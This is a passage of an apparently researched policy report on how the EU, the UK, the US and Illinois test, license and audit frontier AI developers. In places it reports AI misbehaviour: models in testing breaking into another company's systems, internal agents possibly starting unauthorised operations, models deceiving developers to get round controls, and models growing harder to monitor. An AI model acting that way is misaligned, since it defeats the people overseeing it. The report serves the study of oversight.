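Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the act better, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not OpenAI was selling the model. The act's wording supports this reading less, because most of a developer's duties start when it puts a model on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument looks strongest if the developer later releases the model or was already using it for everyday work inside the company, and weaker for an experimental model that the developer never deliberately let out of the lab.

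The exemption also affects what the AI Office finds out, because the duty to report serious incidents belongs to the same set of rules. Küsters notes that this duty relates to models with market access. If testing is exempt, a developer whose unreleased model breaks into another company's systems may have no duty under the act to tell the AI Office. In July both developers announced the incidents themselves, but a developer that expects an investigation to follow has less reason to announce the next one.

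## Government testing of frontier AI in the United States and Britain

Britain and the United States each began by setting up a body that tests frontier models but can't penalise a developer or hold back a release. When the American government wanted two models off the market in June 2026, it had to use export law. The EU first gave its AI Office the power to fine developers and withdraw models, and is still hiring people to use that power.

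### Testers without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards but doesn't regulate. Both began in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute, and neither has a statute of its own. A later government could change or end their work without passing a law.

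Both governments depend on developers for access to models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. They have done so since 2024, and many of the other leading developers followed in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't require anyone to publish anything about the tests.

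In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could do without permission because anyone can download them.

Britain gave its institute's predecessor an initial £100 million in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American body in 2024.

CAISI can't give developers orders, so it influences them mainly by publishing its findings, and it may no longer be able to do that. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses.

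### Five months of building, four days of testing

The best evidence that a state body can test frontier AI is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the British institute published on 1 December 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. The institute had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many of the usual defensive practices, so the models had to find their own way in.

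The results in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). All three models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Nobody was defending the network during the runs, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A company with an alert security team might hold out longer. The institute still judged that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework.

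The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with SpecterOps, a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The tests of that model ran from 10 to 13 November.

Running the models was the cheap part of the testing, at roughly $2,000 for twelve runs of about $168 each. A government can therefore test a developer's model without a developer's computing budget. It does need people who can build a convincing target, but some security experts outside the AI companies can do that.

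Cyberattacks are also unusually easy to test. A model either takes over the network or it doesn't, so testing it on a cyber range is more like measuring a smokestack's emissions than assessing a safety framework. Other dangers are harder to test. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control over an AI system, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The British result is therefore weak evidence that a state body could judge these risks.

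Even a good test quickly becomes too easy for new models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small and weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Less than eight months later, a model had also completed the much harder Zero Energy range. Once a model solves a range in every run, the range can't show whether the next model is more capable. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

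The release of GPT-6.2 Astra did not depend on the institute's result. OpenAI had launched the model about two weeks before the institute published, and had itself rated it "Critical". The institute may have told OpenAI what it found before the launch, but could not have delayed it. The institute's runs measured the model's capabilities, so a regulator deciding on a release would also need to test it with the safeguards on to see what the public can get it to do.

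### An order that promised not to license

The American government became much more involved after April 2026, when Anthropic announced how good Mythos Preview was at hacking. Officials drafted an executive order on early government access to new models. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. Twelve days later, on 2 June, President Trump signed a version that cut the government's time with a new model from 90 days to 30.

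The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the security agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

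This scheme makes CAISI's parent agency only one of several bodies to consult. The NSA knows things about real cyberattacks that CAISI doesn't, which is a reason to put it in charge, but an intelligence agency is less likely to publish what it finds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing budgets and left unclear who would do the technical work of building the test. A developer could also decline to take part.

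### Nineteen days without Fable

Soon after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off access for all its customers to be sure of complying.

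Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic called it a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5 (Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026), and it began restoring access the next day.

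Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this was legally doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the letter to foreigners of every nationality. It also treated using a model as receiving an export. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner controlled technology or source code counts as an export, even within the United States. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's code or weights.

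The government would probably reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the same regulations don't count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Just Security had argued that the courts would quickly block any permit system without a basis in statute. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Anthropic had complied at once and the controls lasted only 19 days, which is shorter than most lawsuits.

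The government was able to act quickly. It forced the withdrawal of a model three days after launch, whereas the FAA left the 737 MAX flying for more than four months after the first crash. But a forced withdrawal is close to the top of the enforcement pyramid, and Anthropic had not broken any published rule beforehand. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, does not judge whether the decision was wise, since that depends on how serious the flaw was. He objects that a problem with a frontier model surprised the government, and that it had to improvise with laws meant for other purposes.

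### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the government got OpenAI to limit a release simply by asking. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad release.

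*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened everyone else. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the outcome as compulsory approval in practice. Ayres and Braithwaite would have predicted OpenAI's response, because persuasion works better when a company has just seen the regulator use a severe sanction. But their enforcement pyramid also assumes that a company knows what it must do to avoid a harsher sanction.

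In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for and declined to publish it. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, can see the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. A Semafor commentary suggests instead that the government has little to hide because it hasn't yet worked out how to do the evaluations. A former technology adviser to the Biden administration had told Politico in June that officials had hired none of the experts they needed and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

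Two months after the framework was finished, outsiders still didn't know which models it covers, who has access to it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare). The last question matters a great deal to Britain, whose institute needs early access to American models. But the framework didn't prevent the institute from testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November.

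De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and mostly criticises the procedure. Outsiders don't know when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or how a developer can appeal. About 100 organisations, chosen without published criteria, had early access to new models. Secrecy about the tests needn't extend to these procedures. For decades the American government published how strong an encryption product had to be before it needed an export licence, while keeping its methods of assessing such products classified.

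### The case for a direct regulator

By the summer, even the leading developers wanted outside testing before release. They disagreed about whether the government should be able to say no.

On 10 June, two days before it lost Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a testing regime based on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the testing agency to have this power from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would require CAISI to test the most capable models but let the developer decide whether to release them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body under federal supervision.

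*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that match Anthropic's position on this point. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Neither was law in early December.

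| Plan | Testing | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary | On paper, the developer |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory once CAISI is ready | The developer |
| Anthropic's proposal | Compulsory | The government can block or reverse it |
| MONITOR Act | Compulsory | The government must approve it |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators work inside the company | The government can block it |

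An approval rule applies only at release, so it would have come too late for the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, which were still unreleased. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed beforehand that the test environment was insecure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at reactors for similar reasons. Such inspectors can become too familiar with the site, as factory auditors did when they returned to the same plant, so an agency would want to rotate its evaluators.

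Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. Models took less than half that time to go from beating the British institute's weakly defended network to beating its hardened one.

That delay is part of Bullock's argument for building an agency early. If AI becomes a grave security problem in the next ten years, or even the next two, Bullock argues that the federal government will have to handle it, because the states have neither the resources nor the constitutional role. An agency can't learn to run complicated technical rules during a crisis, so Bullock wants Congress to start now, even if the first rules are modest. Bullock likes the parts of a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would give CAISI $100 million a year, take it out of NIST and let it write binding rules.

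The argument works only if somebody uses the time well. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI as commerce secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, but argues that a statute would still be there when the politics changed.

### What happens when the tester is late

Khan examined what each provision of OpenAI's blueprint would need in order to work. Its centrepiece, a compulsory test by CAISI, has a deadline. If CAISI misses the deadline, for example because it lacks staff or equipment, the developer may release the model without penalty. The requirement therefore constrains developers only if CAISI has the capacity to finish the test on time, which is least likely when CAISI is busiest.

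Suppose five developers each submit six models or major updates a year, and the agency can test only 20 of the 30 before the deadline. Under OpenAI's rule, the other ten would be released without a completed test, and a developer with something to hide would have an incentive to submit when the queue is longest. If untested models had to wait instead, the backlog would grow by ten a year. After two years, a new model would join a queue of 20, which would take the agency a year to test.

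Europe's medical device certifiers had the second problem, and the EU postponed its deadline. A government with a queue of popular AI products would face the same pressure.

De Mooy, like OpenAI, wants release by default when time runs out, so that a government can't block a product by doing nothing. Any further restriction would need a named legal power and written reasons. Khan would rather give the agency a limited extension, because under OpenAI's rule the model ships if the regulator is overworked. De Mooy's rule is easier to accept for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since Anthropic showed in June that a company can switch one off within a day. Khan's extension makes more sense for a model whose weights are published for download, because nobody can recall it afterward.

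Speed also matters to people who worry about Chinese competition. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign customers. The delays so far have been short, 19 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6, but each came from an improvised response to a single model, and routinely approving every major release would be a much bigger job.

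### Five developers and one small agency

The standard objection to direct regulation is that the government would have to hire too many experts, as the FAA's acting head argued about aircraft. The frontier AI industry has far fewer companies, and Khan thinks this weakens the objection.

OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI certify private assessors. The American government already uses private assessors to check the security of the cloud services it buys, because there are too many for officials to check themselves. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. At that scale, she argues, the government could do the assessments itself, which might be faster than creating a new private industry and would avoid having developers pay their own assessors. Government testers could also work more closely with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. She accepts that the volume of testing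 could grow as companies produce more versions and use more models internally, and that a mix of public and private testing would then be reasonable.

The $100 million a year in the draft bill looks adequate for this. Khan expects the main costs to be scarce experts and secure computers, since running the tests is comparatively cheap. Half the budget would pay for 100 specialists at $500,000 each, or 20 per developer. A staff of 100 would be more than double that of the FAA's office for Boeing, though Boeing makes many kinds of aircraft.

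The difficulty would be paying federal employees that much. OpenAI suggests giving CAISI the flexible hiring rules that Congress created for its semiconductor programme, but Khan points out that these speed up hiring without closing the pay gap with industry. Britain's hiring exemption for its institute does not raise salaries either. Private assessors could pay more, but they would be recruiting from the same few people.

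Most of those people have worked at a frontier developer, and many will want to go back. KPMG obtained the PCAOB's inspection lists through this kind of movement between regulator and industry. Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period between jobs, neither of which appears in OpenAI's blueprint. Each rule would shrink the pool of recruits, so a country with very few experts can't make them very strict.

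Developers would still have influence without hiring anyone. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI and the developers would together work out how to measure recursive self-improvement, using measurements the developers supply. Whoever defines the measure in effect decides what counts as dangerous. Khan doesn't object to CAISI consulting the companies, which have most of the knowledge, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say.

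### Who controls the stop button

A private auditor can be too friendly to the company that pays it, while a government tester can be too obedient to the president or too hostile to a company the president dislikes. Before any of the restrictions, the James Madison Institute argued that a power to hold back models would inevitably become a political tool, and that voluntary testing by CAISI was enough.

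Events that summer gave this objection some support. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress grants that another administration might have restricted the same models for good reasons, but this history makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision was based on security or a grudge. The Center adds that a government choosing "trusted partners" in secret could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other.

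But even without a licensing law, the administration found a power to stop releases and used it against Anthropic, without the notice, published test or right of appeal that a statute could have required. Anthropic responded by asking for such a statute. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the executive restrict a model only temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

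Test results would make those safeguards more useful. The June letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible, so a judge would have had little to review. A report from CAISI or an independent auditor would have given both sides some evidence to argue about.

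## Illinois: yearly audits of frontier developers, and what an auditor can check

While developers and the federal government argued over who should approve new models, California, New York and Illinois passed more modest laws that make the largest frontier developers publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. Only Illinois will also make them hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

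### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53 responds to a shortage of evidence. Because AI changes so quickly, Singer and colleagues explain, early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose those precautions and the evidence behind them. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, an approach known as "trust but verify". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows the same template.

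So far, officials trust what companies report more than they verify it. The company writes the framework, the report on each new model and the account of any incident, so an official who doubts these documents has little independent evidence to check them against. An earlier version of New York's bill would have provided such evidence by requiring a yearly outside audit, but lawmakers dropped the requirement. Latham & Watkins finds nothing like the Illinois audit in either state's law.

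### The Illinois audit

The audit requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts a well-funded laboratory that trains very large models but sells little. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize selling their models, so such companies may well exist.

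The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, covered developers must register with the state's emergency management agency and share the cost of administering the law. Starting a year later, they must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor. The table sets out the terms of the audit.

| | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
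|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result | Whether the auditor may sell the developer other services, and how many years it may stay |
| Competence | Experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety | Who decides whether an auditor is competent |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", which the developer may make the auditor read on its premises without taking notes | Whether the auditor may test a model |
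| Report | Whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and a detailed assessment of internal controls | Whether the developer's precautions are good enough |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report on the developer's website within 30 days of receiving it | When the auditor must finish |

The developer picks and pays the auditor, as in every other audit law examined so far except the experiment in Gujarat. The ban on fees that depend on the result is useful, but the auditor will still want next year's contract. After Enron, Congress also limited the consulting that auditors could do for the companies they audit and required lead partners to rotate, but Illinois didn't explicitly copy either rule.

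The developer also decides what to redact before publication. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, as long as it describes what it removed and why. The auditor sees the originals, but the state receives the same redacted report as the public. No clause requires the developer to give officials an unredacted audit report, although the drafters apparently expected officials to have some, since another clause exempts any that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests.

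The state won't learn much about near misses from incident reports either. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. For example, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident would qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

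### Compliance, but not adequacy

The Act requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Under the section, a developer must have a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages risks from models used only inside the company. The section doesn't specify how cautious the approach must be, so an auditor could fault a developer for having no danger threshold, but not for setting one too high.

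The auditor's assessment of internal controls must also cover whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them real power. An auditor could report, for example, that a safety team exists on paper but product managers routinely overrule it.

The other provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is in the same section, so the audit should cover it too. A developer that called a model low-risk when its own tests suggested otherwise could be in breach even if it had fully followed its framework. But the Act protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would have to show more than that the statement was wrong.

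A developer can still make the audit easier to pass by weakening its framework. On 7 July, the day after the signing, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments. The institute also found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and didn't make clear who had the authority to decide. Illinois will require developers to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, which will make weakened commitments easier to notice but won't prevent them.

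Even a pure compliance audit can require difficult judgements. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. After Anthropic published a new risk report in August, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

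If a framework requires extra precautions above a threshold, an auditor has to decide whether the model has crossed that threshold before judging whether the developer complied. Experts can disagree in good faith about whether it has, as METR and Anthropic did.

### What a million-dollar fine can deter

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, not reporting an incident and not following the company's own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

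By the earlier deterrence formula, the first fine outweighs only precautions that cost less than $1 million, even if the state is certain to detect and punish the breach. A developer that weighed only money would need to expect eight maximum fines before the $20 million safety measure from the earlier example paid for itself ($1 million plus seven times $3 million is $22 million). At the odds in the honest-audit case, it would take 23 separate violations. Under California's flat $1 million cap it would take 67, so Illinois has improved on a very weak deterrent.

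A developer could save money by paying the first fine instead of hiring a good auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a basic audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Few developers would openly choose the fine, but because it could be cheaper, the law depends mostly on other pressures to comply.

Publicity is the most direct of these. The developer must publish its auditor's findings, and journalists will understand a report that the company broke its own safety rules. New York City also relied on publicity, but employers there could avoid it by claiming that the law didn't cover their software. Illinois's thresholds for computing power and revenue are harder to avoid.

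Lawsuits could cost a developer far more than the state's fines. The Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their other rights intact, and an audit that recorded a breach could help them prove negligence. A clean audit could help a developer show that it took reasonable care, which gives it a reason to want one but also to prefer a lenient auditor.

Pressure from customers may matter most to a company that sells to banks, hospitals and governments. Brundage and colleagues want public agencies to require audits before they buy AI for sensitive work, and expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. These pressures are weaker for a model that nobody outside the company can buy yet. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari,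 O'Brien and colleagues. Illinois will require developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries will be confidential.

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the law, said it was about putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Yet the Act gives officials no power to delay a release or withdraw a model because of a bad audit. Illinois can impose a fine, but it has none of the stronger sanctions that sit above fines in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

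### Four levels of confidence

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how sure an auditor is of its conclusions. If an Illinois auditor reports in 2028 that a developer has complied, a scale like this could help readers judge how much to trust the report. An audit at a high level could still conclude, with great confidence, that a company is unsafe.

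| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the reader must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers and written reasoning from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the systems' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions and computing use, and staff in several departments | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
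| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including models' weights and training data | The monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, the chips themselves, and sites inspected at short notice by several teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

A developer might promise to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the score is too high. An AAL-1 auditor reads the developer's results and runs some tests of its own. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's tests, checks the records of the release decision, and confirms that the model on sale is the one the developer tested. An AAL-3 auditor looks for undisclosed models by comparing the company's computing records with the training it has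 disclosed. At AAL-4, the auditor checks that the records are genuine.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level. An auditor could use the right to "reasonably necessary" materials to demand most of the documents an AAL-2 audit needs. But the right covers materials, and a developer might argue that this doesn't include running experiments on its models. Without such experiments, the auditor could confirm that a test report exists but not that repeating the test would give the same result.

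### Why nobody can yet rule out deception

An auditor who examines what a company hands over can't easily tell what is missing. Turning off a safety feature takes little effort, and an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To reach AAL-3, an auditor would need good evidence that nobody had left out anything important. This is why, in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

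Computing records are a promising way to check for hidden models, because training a large model takes a lot of chips and a long time. If the auditor could account for all of a company's computing power, it could set an upper limit on the size of any model the company had hidden. But the company keeps the records, so the auditor needs a way to tell whether someone has altered them.

Companies often have good reason to protect the information that would prove their honesty. Arms inspectors face the same problem when a country must show that it has kept a treaty without revealing how its weapons work. One possible solution in AI is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique that lets a company prove a statement about its data without showing the data. These proofs still take too much computing power to use on a large scale. Researchers have also tried running tests inside protected hardware,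 where the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't see the questions. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute took part in one such trial, which used only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Simpler methods could help in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues suggested rewarding employees who reveal hidden projects and having auditors work permanently inside the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at reactors. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they called both dates uncertain.

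### What outside assessors have seen

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing assessments at AAL-1. These included work by METR and Apollo Research, which mainly studies whether models deceive people. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of included models' written reasoning, versions of models trained not to refuse harmful requests, a few internal documents and one staff interview. The companies also privately vouched for some facts that the assessors couldn't check.

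Most other evaluators could do little more with a model than an ordinary customer could, and they rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch. Companies sometimes changed a model during the tests, or swapped in a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Many companies also declined to promise not to train on the test questions, which could make the next model look safer than it was.

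Access improved soon afterwards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, read the model's unedited reasoning, and see information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small operation on their own, without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

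The companies couldn't veto the industry-wide report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But each company could redact its own confidential information from the report or leave the pilot without the public finding out. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It was slow to object to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions.

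METR then carried out a more detailed assessment, between August and October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It lasted about as long as an AAL-2 audit and looked beyond a single model. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR tell readers about the removal.

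METR doesn't accept payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. An assessor that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it even without being paid, so changing who pays would solve only part of the independence problem. Illinois gives auditors a legal right to the materials they need, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

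The voluntary system also leaves out many developers. METR's website lists 12 model evaluations done in partnership with a developer between March 2023 and September 2026, all of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The best argument for the Illinois law may be that it applies to companies that would not volunteer.

### A few hundred people

Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised evaluation groups and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but its job is to advise a government, not to audit companies in Illinois.

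Brundage has founded a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to develop the field, but it won't fill the gap by itself. He wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it planned some pilot audits but wasn't trying to become the auditor.

Illinois's audits may go ahead despite the shortage, since only a handful of developers are likely to need one. An auditor can also qualify by contracting with experts, so a large accounting firm could hire a few specialists for the technical work and do the rest itself. Brundage and colleagues favour such partnerships. Accounting firms know how to examine controls and keep secrets, but under Europe's Digital Services Act they declined to give assurance on how platforms' algorithms worked. Illinois's audits could likewise check the paperwork carefully but reveal very little about the models.

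Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool of auditors further. Many experts own shares in frontier developers, often because they used to work there, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members own them if they disclose it. They would also let the company's recent employees do narrow technical work under supervision. These rules are looser than good practice in accounting, but probably realistic for a field this small.

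### Yearly audits of models that change every few months

A yearly audit suits a company's safety culture and decision-making better than its models, because culture and decision-making change slowly and findings about them may hold for a year. Findings about models may go out of date sooner. If an auditor had finished examining OpenAI in June 2026, the report would not have covered GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

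Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine slow-changing matters once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for smaller changes. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and would lapse when those conditions changed. But there is no agreement on how big a change should trigger a new review. Auditors would waste time on trivial updates if the threshold were too low, while too high a threshold would let a company change its model a little at a time and keep its clean report.

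Illinois fills part of the gap by making developers publish a risk summary with each new or substantially modified model. The auditor may check that summary months after the public has started using the model.

Each review also gets harder as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Auditors who rely on reading a model's reasoning, as METR did in its pilot, may therefore learn less from it each year.

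### Auditing without an agreed standard

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed rules for auditing a company's books, but frontier AI has no equivalent. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* says that no standards exist for auditing AI's safety and security. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly support audits, concede that nobody has yet produced criteria that are both widely accepted and detailed enough.

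This lets a developer shop for an auditor whose methods suit it. Two auditors could examine the same company, use different tests and disagree about whether it had complied, and a reader could not tell which was right. Critics can fairly say that Illinois has required audits before anyone has set the criteria for judging compliance.

The reply is that a profession develops its standards by doing the work. An auditor who visits several developers can see which precautions work and pass them on to the others. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, RAND and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which has already published its first standard, AEF-1. AEF-1 covers matters such as evaluators' access, freedom to choose their methods and conflicts of interest, and it forbids fees that depend on the findings.

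AEF-1 mostly covers how to conduct an evaluation, though, and doesn't specify how safe a model should be. Early practice can also set a bad precedent, as it did in Europe's platform audits, where auditors often accepted the companies' own definitions of their duties. Illinois's audits will help create a good standard only if the published reports are detailed enough for other experts to criticise the methods, which heavy redaction would prevent.

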